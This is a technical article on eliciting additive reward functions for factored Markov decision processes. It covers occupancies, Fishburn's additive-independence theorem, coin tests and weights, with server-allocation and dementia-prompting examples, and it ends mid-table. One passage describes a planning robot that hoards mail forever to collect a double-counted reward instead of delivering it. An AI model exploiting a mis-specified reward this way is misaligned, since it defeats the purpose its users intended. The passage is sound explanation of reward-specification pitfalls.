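# Eliciting additive reward functions for factored Markov decision processes

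## Factored decision problems and the cost of specifying a reward

Reward elicitation means asking a person what a machine should value, and how much, before it plans on that person's behalf. It draws on decision theory and automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence. The planning problem is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which each step earns a numerical reward and the machine looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Planning algorithms take these rewards as given, so somebody has to supply them. When many variables describe a situation, there are far too many situations to rate one by one.

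Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, addressed this problem in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011). They observed that reward functions often have a good deal of structure, which a designer can use to shorten the specification. The structure they used is additive independence, a condition on the person's preferences under which the reward is a sum of small functions, each about one aspect of the situation. They developed ways to ask for such rewards and to plan before the answers are complete, and tested both on problems from autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves) and assistive technology.

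### The Markov decision process

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of the field, uses the running example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and whether mail is waiting. In each state the robot picks an *action*, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. They cover both the robot's own failures, since a move may fail, and outside events, such as new mail arriving. The Markov assumption, which gives the model its name, is that the present state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future.

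The *reward* r(s,a) is the number earned by taking action a in state s. Boutilier and colleagues split it into a reward for being in the state and a cost for the action, which is equivalent once the cost is subtracted. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Discounting keeps the total finite when the process has no fixed end. It also suits a process that may break down at any step with probability 1 − γ. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the planner wants the policy with the highest expected discounted total.

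Suppose the robot earns 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and 0 in every other state. In a short run, the robot stands idle in the mailroom, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it through the hallway to the office and hands it over. Two of the six states in this run earn 10, so the total is 20. If every action except standing still carries a penalty of 1, the total falls to 16. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one more penalty of 1 for whatever the robot does after the delivery, Boutilier and colleagues value the run at about 12.2.

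Adding up step-by-step rewards assumes that what the person wants can be judged one state at a time. Boutilier and colleagues give two counterexamples. A person may want the lab tidy as soon as possible after nine tomorrow morning, or may want mail never to sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. Neither wish can be judged from the present state alone, because the example's state description leaves out the clock time and the age of the mail. A designer can add these variables, but each one multiplies the number of states.

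### Occupancy, and why value is linear in the reward

Written out, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the courses that events might take. The same total can be sorted by state and action instead of by time. Let the *occupancy* f(s,a) be the expected discounted number of steps that the policy spends in state s taking action a:

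f(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

Each such step earns r(s,a), so

V(π) = Σ f(s,a) · r(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

The transition probabilities and the policy determine the occupancies, independently of the reward. The policy's value is the sum of these occupancies, each multiplied by its entry in the reward r. Value is therefore linear in r, so doubling one entry doubles that entry's contribution and leaves the others unchanged.

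*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier's other 2011 paper, treats policies and occupancies as interchangeable. Dividing f(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The possible occupancies are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, one per state, which require the discounted time spent in a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. When the reward is known, finding the best policy is thus a linear program, a standard and tractable kind of optimisation.

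Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, a designer can sometimes choose between policies without knowing the rewards exactly. For example, consider a computer that either works or has failed. If it works now, it still works at the next step with probability 0.95. If it has failed, it recovers unaided with probability 0.0475, and a reboot always restores it. The discount factor is 0.9 and the computer starts out working. Under the policy "reboot after every failure", the occupancy of the working state is about 9.57 and that of the failed state about 0.43. Under "never reboot", the occupancies are 7.60 and 2.40. If each working step has reward 1, each failed step has reward 0, and each reboot has a penalty c, the first policy has value 9.57 − 0.43c and the second has value 7.60. Rebooting is therefore the better of the two as long as c is below about 4.6, so a designer who is sure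 that c is less than 4 can choose between them without knowing its exact value.

### States made of variables

Six features describe the office robot's state: the robot's location, the lab's tidiness, whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether there is an outstanding coffee request, and whether the robot has coffee. Location and tidiness have five possible values each, and the other four features are yes-or-no, so there are 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Adding another yes-or-no feature would double the number to 800. A *factored MDP* is an MDP whose states are represented as combinations of variables like these rather than as entries in a list.

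The saving comes from writing the transition probabilities separately for each variable. A full table for the action "move counterclockwise" needs a probability for every pair of present and next states, which is 400² = 160,000 numbers. But the robot's next location depends only on its present location, the lab's next tidiness depends only on its present tidiness, and the same holds for the other variables. Boutilier and colleagues therefore need only 66 numbers: 25 for location, 25 for tidiness and 4 for each of the yes-or-no features. Under other actions, a variable can depend on several others. For example, whether a coffee request is still open after a delivery attempt depends on where the robot is, whether it has coffee and whether there was a request. The table for that feature is larger, but it includes only the few variables that affect it. For n yes-or-no variables, each depending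 on at most k others, n·2ᵏ probabilities suffice for an action as long as its effects on different variables are not correlated, but the saving disappears if every variable depends on all the others.

Locality in the dynamics does not shorten the reward, because the dynamics depend on what causes what, while the reward depends on what somebody cares about. The robot's location affects nearly everything it does, yet the user may not care where it is. Tidiness and coffee requests evolve separately, yet a user might mind a late coffee far more when the lab is a mess. With the seven actions that the survey lists, a reward table for the robot has 400 × 7 = 2,800 entries, and the 66 numbers do not remove any of them.

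Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, make the extra step explicit. In their example, a system administrator looks after a ring of m computers and can reboot one per step. Without a reboot, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if its neighbour in the ring is working and 0.475 if the neighbour has failed. Two more probabilities cover a machine that is already down, so twenty machines need 80 numbers, although the network has over a million states. Guestrin and colleagues then assume separately that the reward is a sum of local functions, each of which depends on a few variables. Here the administrator earns a fixed sum for every working machine. If the reward instead depended on which combination of machines was working, because some services need three particular machines at once, the same 80 numbers would still describe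 the dynamics, but the reward could need a separate value for each of the million or so states.

The reward table can be shortened somewhat without assuming that the reward is a sum. Boutilier and colleagues suppose that the robot's user cares only about undelivered mail, unfilled coffee requests and the tidiness of the lab. This leaves 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations that need a reward, instead of 400 states. But the reduction is justified only if the user states that nothing else matters, and the table still doubles with each yes-or-no variable added. They point to the independence assumptions of multiattribute utility theory, the study of preferences over things with several aspects, as another way to keep rewards compact.

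### Why the numbers are hard to supply

Stating a reward precisely often takes people a good deal of thought and time, as Regan and Boutilier (2009) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Part of the difficulty is that people can usually tell good situations from bad ones, and often rank them, but planning requires knowing how many late coffees are as bad as one undelivered letter. Decision analysts have long documented that people are bad at putting exact numbers on the strength of their preferences. The reboot example suggests why this need not prevent a good decision, since a very rough answer may be accurate enough to settle the choice.

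Specifying a reward is also laborious because, in principle, every combination of state and action needs its own reward value. Even the teaching example of a robot that carries mail and coffee has 2,800 entries, more than anyone would fill in with care. Guestrin and colleagues ran their planning algorithms on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

In sequential problems, unlike single decisions, a person may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term prospects. In the example above, the state in which the robot stands in the office holding the mail rightly has an immediate reward of 0, because the planner works out that a reward of 10 is one step away. A user might still rate this state highly because delivery is so close. If the user assigns 10 to holding mail too, they count the delivery twice, and the robot can earn the maximum at every step by standing still with the mail forever.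 Handing it over would incur a penalty of 1 and expose the robot to the next arrival, so the robot never delivers it.

Such a confusion would be especially harmful when a designer wants to split the reward into parts, because long-run value need not be a sum of local terms even when the reward is. In the ring of computers, the long-run benefit of keeping machine 3 running depends on machine 4, even though the administrator's pay for machine 3 does not. If machine 4 is working, a failure of machine 3 halves machine 4's chance of surviving the next step. If machine 4 is already down, the failure does little further harm to it. A person who considers the machines' future when answering questions about them will therefore report interactions that come from the dynamics, which the planner's transition probabilities already include.

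A designer can estimate the dynamics without asking anyone questions, by letting the system run and recording which states follow which, though some uncertainty remains where data are thin. These records do not contain the reward. In *Robust Online Optimization*, Regan and Boutilier make an exception for the simplest objectives, which consist of a measurable quantity such as money per working machine. Otherwise the reward depends on what a person wants, and the designer may have to elicit it again for each new user, because two people can want different things from the same robot in the same building.

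Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour instead of asking about it. It assumes that whoever is acting does nearly the best they can according to their own preferences. It also needs the behaviour in a form that matches the machine's states and actions, which is awkward when a person walks to the mailroom and a robot moves on wheels. Regan and Boutilier treat the two approaches as compatible, because observed choices and answers to questions both rule out some reward functions. Their planning methods can work with whatever set remains.

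### Where the subject comes from

Decision theorists studied when a preference over many attributes can be expressed as a sum before planning researchers used the idea. Peter Fishburn worked on the conditions in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book turned the theory into a practical method for decision analysts, who assessed a client's preferences one attribute at a time. Most of the decisions they analyzed were made only once, such as where to build an airport. MDPs were developed separately in operations research, starting with Richard Bellman's work in 1957 and Ronald Howard's in 1960, and the reward was given as part of the problem.

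Factored planning brought the two closer in the 1990s. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, planned directly with compact descriptions of the dynamics and a decision tree for the reward, so that states with no relevant differences shared one computation. They aimed to save computing time, and the designer still had to provide the tree.

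Reward elicitation for MDPs grew out of work on single decisions. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, elicited a user's utilities step by step and judged each option by the most the user could lose by choosing it, given what was still unknown. Regan and Boutilier's 2009 paper extended this approach to MDPs. It used simple questions about whether a reward exceeds a given number, and found near-optimal policies without determining the full reward function. The paper on additive rewards followed in 2011. Two years later, Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* made the questions part of the planning algorithm, with a tutor comparing sequences of rewards when the order of the individual rewards is known but their sizes are not.

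## What additive independence claims and how to test it

An additive reward is a sum of terms, one for each component. A component is a variable, or a small group of variables, that the user values separately. For the office robot, one term might depend on the tidiness of the lab and another on whether mail is waiting. Additivity is a strong claim about the user, because it requires a tidy lab to be worth the same whether or not mail is waiting. A designer can test this claim by asking the user to choose between gambles.

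### Lotteries with equal marginals

In decision theory, a *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. When outcomes have several components, a lottery also determines how likely each value of each component is, taken singly. These single-component probabilities are the lottery's *marginals*, and different lotteries can share them. Boutilier, in *2534 Lecture 3*, gives the following pair of lotteries over two yes-or-no components, relabelled here for the robot:

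| Outcome | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tidy, mail delivered | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Lab untidy, mail delivered | 0 | 0.12 |
| Lab tidy, mail waiting | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Lab untidy, mail waiting | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In both lotteries the lab is tidy with probability 0.6 and the mail is delivered with probability 0.3. Under lottery A, delivered mail always comes with a tidy lab, while under lottery B the mail and the lab are unrelated. A person's preferences satisfy *additive independence* if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals, such as A and B.

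Anyone whose utility is a sum meets this condition. Suppose a tidy lab is worth 10 and delivered mail 6. Each lottery then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.8, which depends only on the marginals. If having a tidy lab and delivered mail together adds another 5, lottery A is worth 9.3 and lottery B only 8.7, so the person prefers A.

### Fishburn's theorem

The converse is less obvious. Peter Fishburn proved it in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965): if a person is indifferent between lotteries with equal marginals, the person's utility can be written as

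u(x₁, …, xₙ) = u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

with one function for each component. The theorem assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility and that every combination of component values is possible. It needs no assumption that utility is continuous, and the components need not be quantities, so they can be rooms or colours as well as costs.

The proof for two components is short. Choose any reference outcome (x°, y°) and compare two fair coins. One coin gives (x, y) or (x°, y°), and the other gives (x, y°) or (x°, y). Each coin gives x half the time and y half the time, so the marginals are equal and the person is indifferent. The expected utilities are therefore equal:

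½·u(x, y) + ½·u(x°, y°) = ½·u(x, y°) + ½·u(x°, y)

Rearranging gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y°) + [u(x°, y) − u(x°, y°)]

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket depends only on y, so the equation has the additive form stated in the theorem. For more than two components, Fishburn changes them from their reference values one at a time and adds the resulting equations.

The component functions are unique, except that the designer may shift the zero point of each one separately or change the unit of all of them together. So if a tidy lab adds 10 and delivered mail adds 6, the ratio of 10 to 6 is a fact about the user.

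Because the proof uses only fair coins, a person who passes every fair-coin comparison meets the full condition. Fishburn (1970) points out in *Utility Theory for Decision Making* that this shortcut can fail when some combinations of values are impossible. Suppose that two components each have the values 1, 2 and 3, but only six combinations can occur: (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (3,3) and (3,1). No fair-coin comparison can be built from these six, so the person passes without being tested. But u can be a sum over the components only if u(1,1) + u(2,2) + u(3,3) equals u(1,2) + u(2,3) + u(3,1), and a designer can check this only with lotteries over three outcomes. Factored MDPs can easily have impossible combinations. For example, a robot with a single gripper could never hold mail and coffee at once.

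### The coin test

The simplest check compares two fair coin flips over the best and worst values of two components, with everything else fixed. A *matched coin* gives either the best of both components or the worst of both. A *mixed coin* gives either the best of the first and the worst of the second, or the reverse. Under additive independence, the person is indifferent between the two coins. A preference for either shows that the components interact, and the difference between the coins' expected utilities measures how much.

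If both components have only two values, this one comparison is enough to test whether they are additively independent. With more values, a person's preferences could pass the test at the extremes and still have an interaction in the middle. Fishburn's example is a bridge whose cost and completion time are both uncertain. He takes $100 million and four years as the reference and needs only the comparisons that include a coin flip between this reference and some other cost and time. Components with m and k values need (m − 1)(k − 1) comparisons, so the five levels of tidiness and the two states of the mail need four.

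A designer cannot feasibly check the whole reward this way. A utility over n yes-or-no components has 2ⁿ values, while a sum has only n + 1 free parameters, so 2ⁿ − n − 1 separate equalities must hold, which is more than a million for twenty components. The designer can test the pairs that look likely to interact and must rely on judgement for the rest. One clear failure is enough to reject additivity, but most of the assumption remains unchecked after a few successful tests.

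### Preferential independence and utility independence

Preferential independence and utility independence are weaker conditions that are easy to mistake for additive independence. A component is *preferentially independent* of the others if the person ranks its values in the same order whatever values the others take. The course notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* give the example of a traveller who prefers an afternoon flight to a morning one at any ticket price. A component is *utility independent* of the others if the person also ranks gambles over its values in the same order whatever fixed values the others take. If the traveller finds a noon flight exactly as good as a coin toss between morning and afternoon when the ticket is cheap, the same must hold when it is expensive.

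In symbols, x is utility independent of y if

u(x, y) = a(y) + b(y)·v(x), with b(y) positive.

Under utility independence, a change in y can shift or stretch the scale on which the person values x, but cannot change its shape. Additive independence also requires the stretch factor b to be the same for every y, so a change in y can only shift the scale. If departure time matters twice as much to a traveller on an expensive ticket as on a cheap one, the traveller's preferences can satisfy utility independence but not additive independence.

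The function u(x, y) = xy, with x and y each equal to 1 or 2, satisfies both of the weaker conditions but not additive independence. The four outcomes are worth 4, 2, 2 and 1. The weaker conditions hold because a higher x is better at either value of y, and raising y from 1 to 2 only doubles the scale for x. Even the ranking of the outcomes can be written as a sum, since log(xy) = log x + log y and taking logarithms preserves order. Additive independence fails because the matched coin is worth (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the mixed coin is worth (2 + 2)/2 = 2.

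Somebody whose utility is log x + log y would agree with this person on every choice between sure outcomes but would be indifferent between the two coins. The definition uses lotteries because rankings of sure outcomes cannot distinguish these two people. The difference also affects planning. If the reward is xy, a policy that spends half its steps at (2,2) and half at (1,1) earns 2.5 per step on average, while a policy that is always at (1,2) earns 2. If the reward is log x + log y, the two policies tie.

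Ralph Keeney introduced utility independence in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) and showed that additive utility is a special case of the forms it allows. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, derived three forms from assumptions of this type: a sum, a product, and a "quasi-additive" form that adds product terms to a sum. A designer who has established only utility independence therefore still has to check whether the product terms are zero.

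A stronger version of preferential independence applies to groups of components. The person's choice between two outcomes that agree on some components must not depend on the shared values. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace this condition to work on consumer demand in the 1940s. With three or more components and some technical assumptions, it guarantees that some sum ranks all sure outcomes correctly. That sum may still rank gambles incorrectly, since the product xyz also satisfies the condition.

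Additive independence is different from the "independence" axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a person who is indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent to swapping one for the other inside a larger lottery. The usual argument for the axiom is that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another, so they cannot interact. Someone who will receive either a left shoe or a right shoe, for example, never has both. But the components of a state occur together, and a person can obey the axiom while caring a great deal about how they combine. People often violate the axiom, as Fishburn and Wakker note. This complicates the coin test, because someone who rejects one of the coins may be departing from expected utility rather than revealing an interaction between components.

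### Correlation in the dynamics

Additive independence concerns preferences, not probabilities. In lottery A the mail and the lab were strongly correlated, but a user with additive preferences was indifferent to the correlation. In the ring of computers, machines also tend to fail together, because a failed machine endangers its neighbour. If an administrator receives a reward of 1 per step for each working machine, and two machines each work half the time, the average reward is 1 per step whether the machines fail together, take turns or fail independently.

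For a policy, the occupancies play the part of probabilities. If the reward is a sum, then

V(π) = Σᵢ Σᵥ fᵢ(v)·rᵢ(v)

where fᵢ(v) is the expected discounted number of steps at which component i has value v. Two policies with the same occupancies for each component have the same value, however differently the components coincide along the way.

Hoey and Grześ (2011), in *Distributed Control of Situated Assistance in Large Domains with Many Tasks*, designed a system that prompts people with dementia through household tasks such as making tea and toast. They assumed additive utility independence between subtasks, although the subtasks are far from independent in the dynamics. A person may ignore a prompt or switch suddenly from one task to another, perhaps leaving the stove on, and water has to be boiled before it is poured. These facts about the dynamics are compatible with an additive reward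 because they concern what is likely or possible. Hoey and Grześ also assumed that each state feature and each action matters to only one subtask, which they acknowledged is not strictly true in their setting. They tested the system in simulation, so the results do not show whether people with dementia or their carers have additive preferences.

### Sums over time

The value of a policy in an MDP is a sum of discounted rewards over time. Additivity over the components of the reward is a separate assumption. For example, a reward of xy at each step is additive over time but not over components.

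Fishburn gives conditions under which preferences over a fixed number of periods can be represented by a discounted sum. The person must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever each period's outcomes have the same probabilities in both, which is additive independence with periods in place of components. The person must also rank lotteries over a single period the same way whichever period it is, and moving everything one period earlier must not change a preference.

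Fishburn was openly sceptical about these conditions, and in one exercise he asks whether the reader can imagine a situation in which any of them seems reasonable. In his example, which concerns income over two years, a matched coin pays $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both, and a mixed coin pays $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other. He suspected that many people would prefer the mixed coin because it rules out two years of poverty in a row. He thought indifference more plausible when the components are of different kinds. The assumption is easier to accept for successive minutes of a computer's uptime than for a person's yearly income, but anyone who models a problem as an MDP has accepted it in some form.

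Additivity over time fails most clearly when the person values a pattern of behaviour. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. When the coin test is applied across the two moments, the matched coin gives either a request followed by a delivery or neither, and the mixed coin gives either a request with no delivery or a delivery that nobody requested. Both coins give a request half the time and a delivery half the time, but the robot can earn the reward only under the matched coin, so no sum of one term for the request and another for the delivery can reproduce the reward.

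The usual fix is to add a state variable that records whether a request is outstanding. Bacchus and colleagues observe that finding a good set of extra variables by hand takes considerable cleverness, and they give an algorithm that constructs them from a logical description of the behaviour. Once the state contains the relevant history, the rewards again add up over time. But the reward now depends on the delivery and the outstanding request together, so these two variables have to form one component. A designer who gives each its own term will make the same mistake as before.

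Bacchus and colleagues also write the reward at each step as a sum, with one term for every logical formula that is true. They correctly remark that this is not restrictive, because a formula may describe an entire state, so any reward function can be written as a sum with one term per state. Additivity restricts the reward function only when the terms must depend on separate, small components.

### Complements, substitutes and a loud prompt

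Economists call goods *complements* if they are worth more together, like left and right shoes, and *substitutes* if they are worth less together, like apples and pears for somebody who wants one piece of fruit. In the coin test, people prefer the matched coin for complements and the mixed coin for substitutes. If a pair of shoes is worth 1 and a single shoe is worth nothing, the matched coin is worth 0.5 and the mixed coin is worth 0. If one piece of fruit is worth 1 and a second adds nothing, the matched coin is worth 0.5 and the mixed coin is worth 1. Two servers that hold copies of the same file are substitutes, so a fixed reward for each working server would overstate the value of keeping both up.

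Some interactions are less visible. Hoey and Grześ attach a cost to prompts because they want people to do things unaided whenever possible. Suppose that a designer adds a term for the volume of a prompt and another for whether the person is distressed. Suppose also that a loud prompt is worse when the person is distressed, with these rewards:

| | Quiet prompt | Loud prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Person calm | 0 | −1 |
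| Person distressed | −5 | −9 |

A carer would choose the quiet prompt in both rows and the calm person in both columns, so questions about sure outcomes would not show that volume and distress interact. The matched coin is worth (0 − 9)/2 = −4.5 and the mixed coin is worth (−1 − 5)/2 = −3. These values differ because loudness lowers the reward by 1 when the person is calm and by 4 when the person is distressed, so the two variables are not additively independent. The designer can treat them as one component with four values and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. If distress also interacts with other variables, the groups overlap and the designer needs generalized additive independence, a weaker assumption that Braziunas and Boutilier adopt in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007).

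Before merging anything, the designer should find out why the carer dislikes loud prompts to a distressed person. The noise may be more unpleasant when the person is already distressed, which is an interaction in the reward. Or the carer may expect the noise to prolong the distress, which is an effect on future states and belongs in the transition probabilities.

### What a gamble over one step means

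When a decision analyst asks about the site of an airport, each outcome of a gamble describes the whole result, whereas a reward in an MDP covers only one step of a continuing process. To apply Fishburn's theorem to that reward, the designer has to describe an artificial gamble in which a coin decides the situation at one step t, and everything before and after that step is the same either way. The total discounted reward is then γᵗ times the reward at step t, plus an amount that the coin cannot affect. The person's choices between such gambles therefore depend only on the expected reward at step t.

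If the future is not held fixed, the person will compare long-run values, and in the ring of computers the machines interact in those values even though they do not interact in the reward. The coin test would then give the wrong result. Suppose machine 4, if working, survives the next step with probability 0.95 when machine 3 is working and 0.475 when machine 3 has failed, and that failed machines stay failed. A matched coin leaves both machines working or both failed, and a mixed coin leaves exactly one working. Under either coin, the administrator earns an average of 1 now. But at the next step, machine 4 is working with probability 0.475 after the matched coin and about 0.24 after the mixed one. An administrator who looks ahead will therefore prefer the matched coin, even though the reward is a sum.

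The question must also fix the past, because a delivery may be worth something only after a request. A usable question about the loud prompt would state the history and specify that the coin's result makes no difference to what happens later. The carer might be told that the person has been washing their hands for a minute, that a coin will decide both the volume of the next prompt and whether the person is distressed while it plays, and that ten seconds later the person will be equally calm and equally likely to finish whatever the coin showed. Carers may find this hard to imagine, since they normally care about distress partly because of what it leads to.

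## What remains to be specified once the reward is a sum

A designer who accepts additive independence still has to supply *local values*, which compare the values of a single component, and *weights*, which compare the components with each other. Together they give the reward:

r(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁·v₁(x₁) + … + λₙ·vₙ(xₙ)

The *local value function* vᵢ assigns 0 to the worst value of component i, 1 to the best, and a number in between to each of the others. The weight λᵢ is how much the reward rises when component i goes from its worst value to its best and nothing else changes. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, call the weights scaling constants because they convert the separate scales to a common one. Additive independence guarantees that each component's best and worst values stay the same whatever values the other components take, so a designer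 can fix the ends of each local scale without mentioning the rest of the state.

Boutilier illustrates the formula with a car buyer. Red has a local value of 1, blue 0.7 and grey 0. Two doors have a local value of 1, and a 280-horsepower engine has a local value of 0.7 on a scale from 150 to 350 horsepower. The weights are 0.2 for colour, 0.3 for doors and 0.5 for power. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower is therefore worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The weights add up to 1, so the best car is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0.

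A component's weight depends on its range as well as on the buyer's taste, so it does not measure importance alone. Suppose the manufacturer discontinues the 350-horsepower engine. The best engine is now the one with 280 horsepower, and going from worst to best adds 0.35 instead of 0.5. Once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the weight of power is about 0.41, although the buyer's taste has not changed. If a designer asks "how important is power?" without giving the range, the answer has no definite meaning.

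### Counting the free numbers

The designer can choose the zero point and the unit of a reward function freely. Adding a constant c to the reward of every state and action adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, and doubling every reward doubles every value, so neither change affects which policy is best. The zero point does matter if the process stops when a task is complete, because a bonus for every step would then favour policies that take longer to finish. The unit has to be the same throughout, because doubling the rewards for states but not the costs of actions may change which policy is best.

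Consider n components with m values each. Without any structure, the designer has to give a reward to each of the mⁿ combinations, less the two arbitrary numbers, so there are mⁿ − 2 free numbers. If the reward is a sum, each local value function has m − 2 intermediate values, and the n weights have only n − 1 free numbers because they add up to 1. The total is

n(m − 2) + (n − 1) = n(m − 1) − 1

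With ten components of four values each, additivity reduces the number of free parameters from 1,048,574 to 29, of which 20 are local values and 9 are weights. With twenty yes-or-no components, it reduces the number from the same 1,048,574 to 19, all of them weights, since a yes-or-no component has no intermediate values.

The office robot's user cared about undelivered mail, coffee requests and five levels of tidiness, so a reward function over the 20 combinations has 18 free numbers. If the user's preferences are additive, 5 numbers are enough, three for the local values of the intermediate levels of tidiness and two for the weights. A fixed penalty for every action except standing still adds a sixth.

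Braziunas and Boutilier describe the 20 values as local, because a person can give them while thinking about one component, and the 9 weights as global, because they require comparisons across components. Additivity therefore leaves few of the difficult comparisons, but somebody still has to decide how much a tidy lab counts against delivered mail.

Published counts can be higher than these because researchers do not always remove the arbitrary numbers. In *Robust Online Optimization*, Regan and Boutilier tested their algorithms on random problems with seven yes-or-no variables, three or four of which affected the reward. They counted two parameters for each of these variables, giving a reward "dimension" of 6 or 8, whereas the formula above gives 2 or 3 free numbers.

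### The value of a policy, component by component

With an additive reward, a policy's value depends only on its component occupancies fᵢ(x), the expected discounted number of steps at which component i has the value x. In terms of weights and local values, it is

V(π) = Σᵢ λᵢ · [ Σₓ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ(x) ]

The bracketed term is the policy's score on component i alone, and the weights combine these scores. When the reward includes a penalty for actions, the action counts as another component with its own occupancies.

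Suppose that an office robot can give priority either to the mail or to tidying the lab. To keep the example small, the lab has three levels of tidiness. The discount factor is 0.9, so the occupancies of each component add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The two policies might have these occupancies:

| | Mail first | Tidying first |
|---|---|---|
| Lab messy | 5 | 1 |
| Lab half tidy | 3 | 3 |
| Lab tidy | 2 | 6 |
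| Mail waiting | 1 | 4 |
| No mail waiting | 9 | 6 |

If h is the local value of a half-tidy lab, "mail first" scores 2 + 3h on tidiness and 9 on mail, while "tidying first" scores 6 + 3h and 6. Tidying first is better by 4 times the weight of tidiness minus 3 times the weight of mail. If the two weights add up to 1, it is better when tidiness has a weight above 3/7, or about 0.43. The value of h makes no difference because the lab is half tidy equally often under both policies. How often the mail was waiting while the lab was messy doesn't matter either, and the table leaves it out.

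Dividing the occupancies by 10 turns each policy into a lottery over states, which makes the link to Fishburn's condition exact. For example, if we choose step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the lab is messy at that step with probability 0.5 under "mail first". Dividing the component occupancies by 10 gives the marginals of this lottery.

However, the planner cannot treat the components separately. A single robot has limited time, so it may be impossible to keep the lab tidy for 6 discounted steps and also keep the mail cleared for 9. Determining which occupancies are achievable together requires the full dynamics. Additivity is far more reliable at reducing the number of questions for the person than at reducing the computation.

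An additive reward helps with one part of the computation. When the reward is uncertain, a planner can restrict its search for the best policy under the true reward to the *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one reward function that is still possible. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, counted these policies in random problems with yes-or-no variables. With two variables in the reward, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from about 3 to 11 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64. With 64 states, the average rose from about 2 to more than 6,000 as the number of reward variables grew from one to four, and the average time to find them all rose from about a second to over 22 hours. A large state space is therefore manageable if the reward has few parameters, but even an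 additive reward with few terms can leave a planner with many policies to consider.

### Allocating resources to servers

Regan and Boutilier tested their methods for additive rewards in two fields, and related papers describe a model from each. In the autonomic computing model in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, two servers share three units of computing resources, and each server faces one of three levels of demand. There are ten ways to divide the units if some may stay idle, and nine combinations of demand, which makes 90 states. With ten actions, a full reward table has 900 entries.

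The reward is the utility of each server minus the cost of moving resources:

r = u₁(n₁, d₁) + u₂(n₂, d₂) − reallocation cost

Here nᵢ is the number of units at server i, and dᵢ is the demand on it. A server can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 units under each of three levels of demand, so its utility function has 12 entries, and the two servers have 24 in total. The designer can set three of these arbitrarily by choosing a zero point for each server and a common unit of utility, which leaves 21 to specify.

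Only part of the reduction from 900 to 24 comes from the independence of the servers. Separating the utility of a state from the cost of an action reduces the table to 90 utilities plus the reallocation costs. Treating the servers as independent then reduces the 90 utilities to 24. If every unit moved costs the same, one number covers all the reallocation costs. If each change from one division to another had its own cost, there would be up to 90 more numbers, and the costs would outnumber the utilities.

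Each component in this model is a server with two variables, its units and its demand. Rewarding the two variables separately would reduce the 24 entries to 14, with four for units and three for demand on each server. But an extra unit would then be worth the same to an idle server as to an overloaded one. If the allocation doesn't affect future demand, a planner with this reward would ignore demand when moving resources, which defeats the purpose of the system.

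Rewards in this field can be computed rather than judged by a person. Regan and Boutilier note that calculating what a server gains from additional resources can take a lot of computation. A short list of parameters also helps here, because it limits how many of these calculations the system has to run.

### Prompting a person with dementia

The COACH system guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands. It is designed to help them finish each task while leaving them as much independence as possible. Boutilier notes that its reward function represents the preferences of patients and caregivers, and that designers assessed these preferences indirectly, through observation and criticism of policies.

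In the variant that Regan and Boutilier used for *Robust Online Optimization*, the task has 14 steps. The state consists of the number of steps completed (t), the delay on the current step from 0 to "5 or more" (d), and a record of whether a prompt has already failed on this step and how strong it was (f). At each moment the system can do nothing, give a prompt at one of five levels of intrusiveness, or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to move the person on, but all prompts work less well after a long delay or a failed prompt. The reward is

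r(t, d, f, a) = r_goal(t) + r_progress(d = 0) + r_delay(d) + r_prompt(a)

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| r_goal(t) | A large reward when all 14 steps are complete, and 0 before that |
| r_progress(d = 0) | A small reward for reaching a new step, which resets the delay to 0 |
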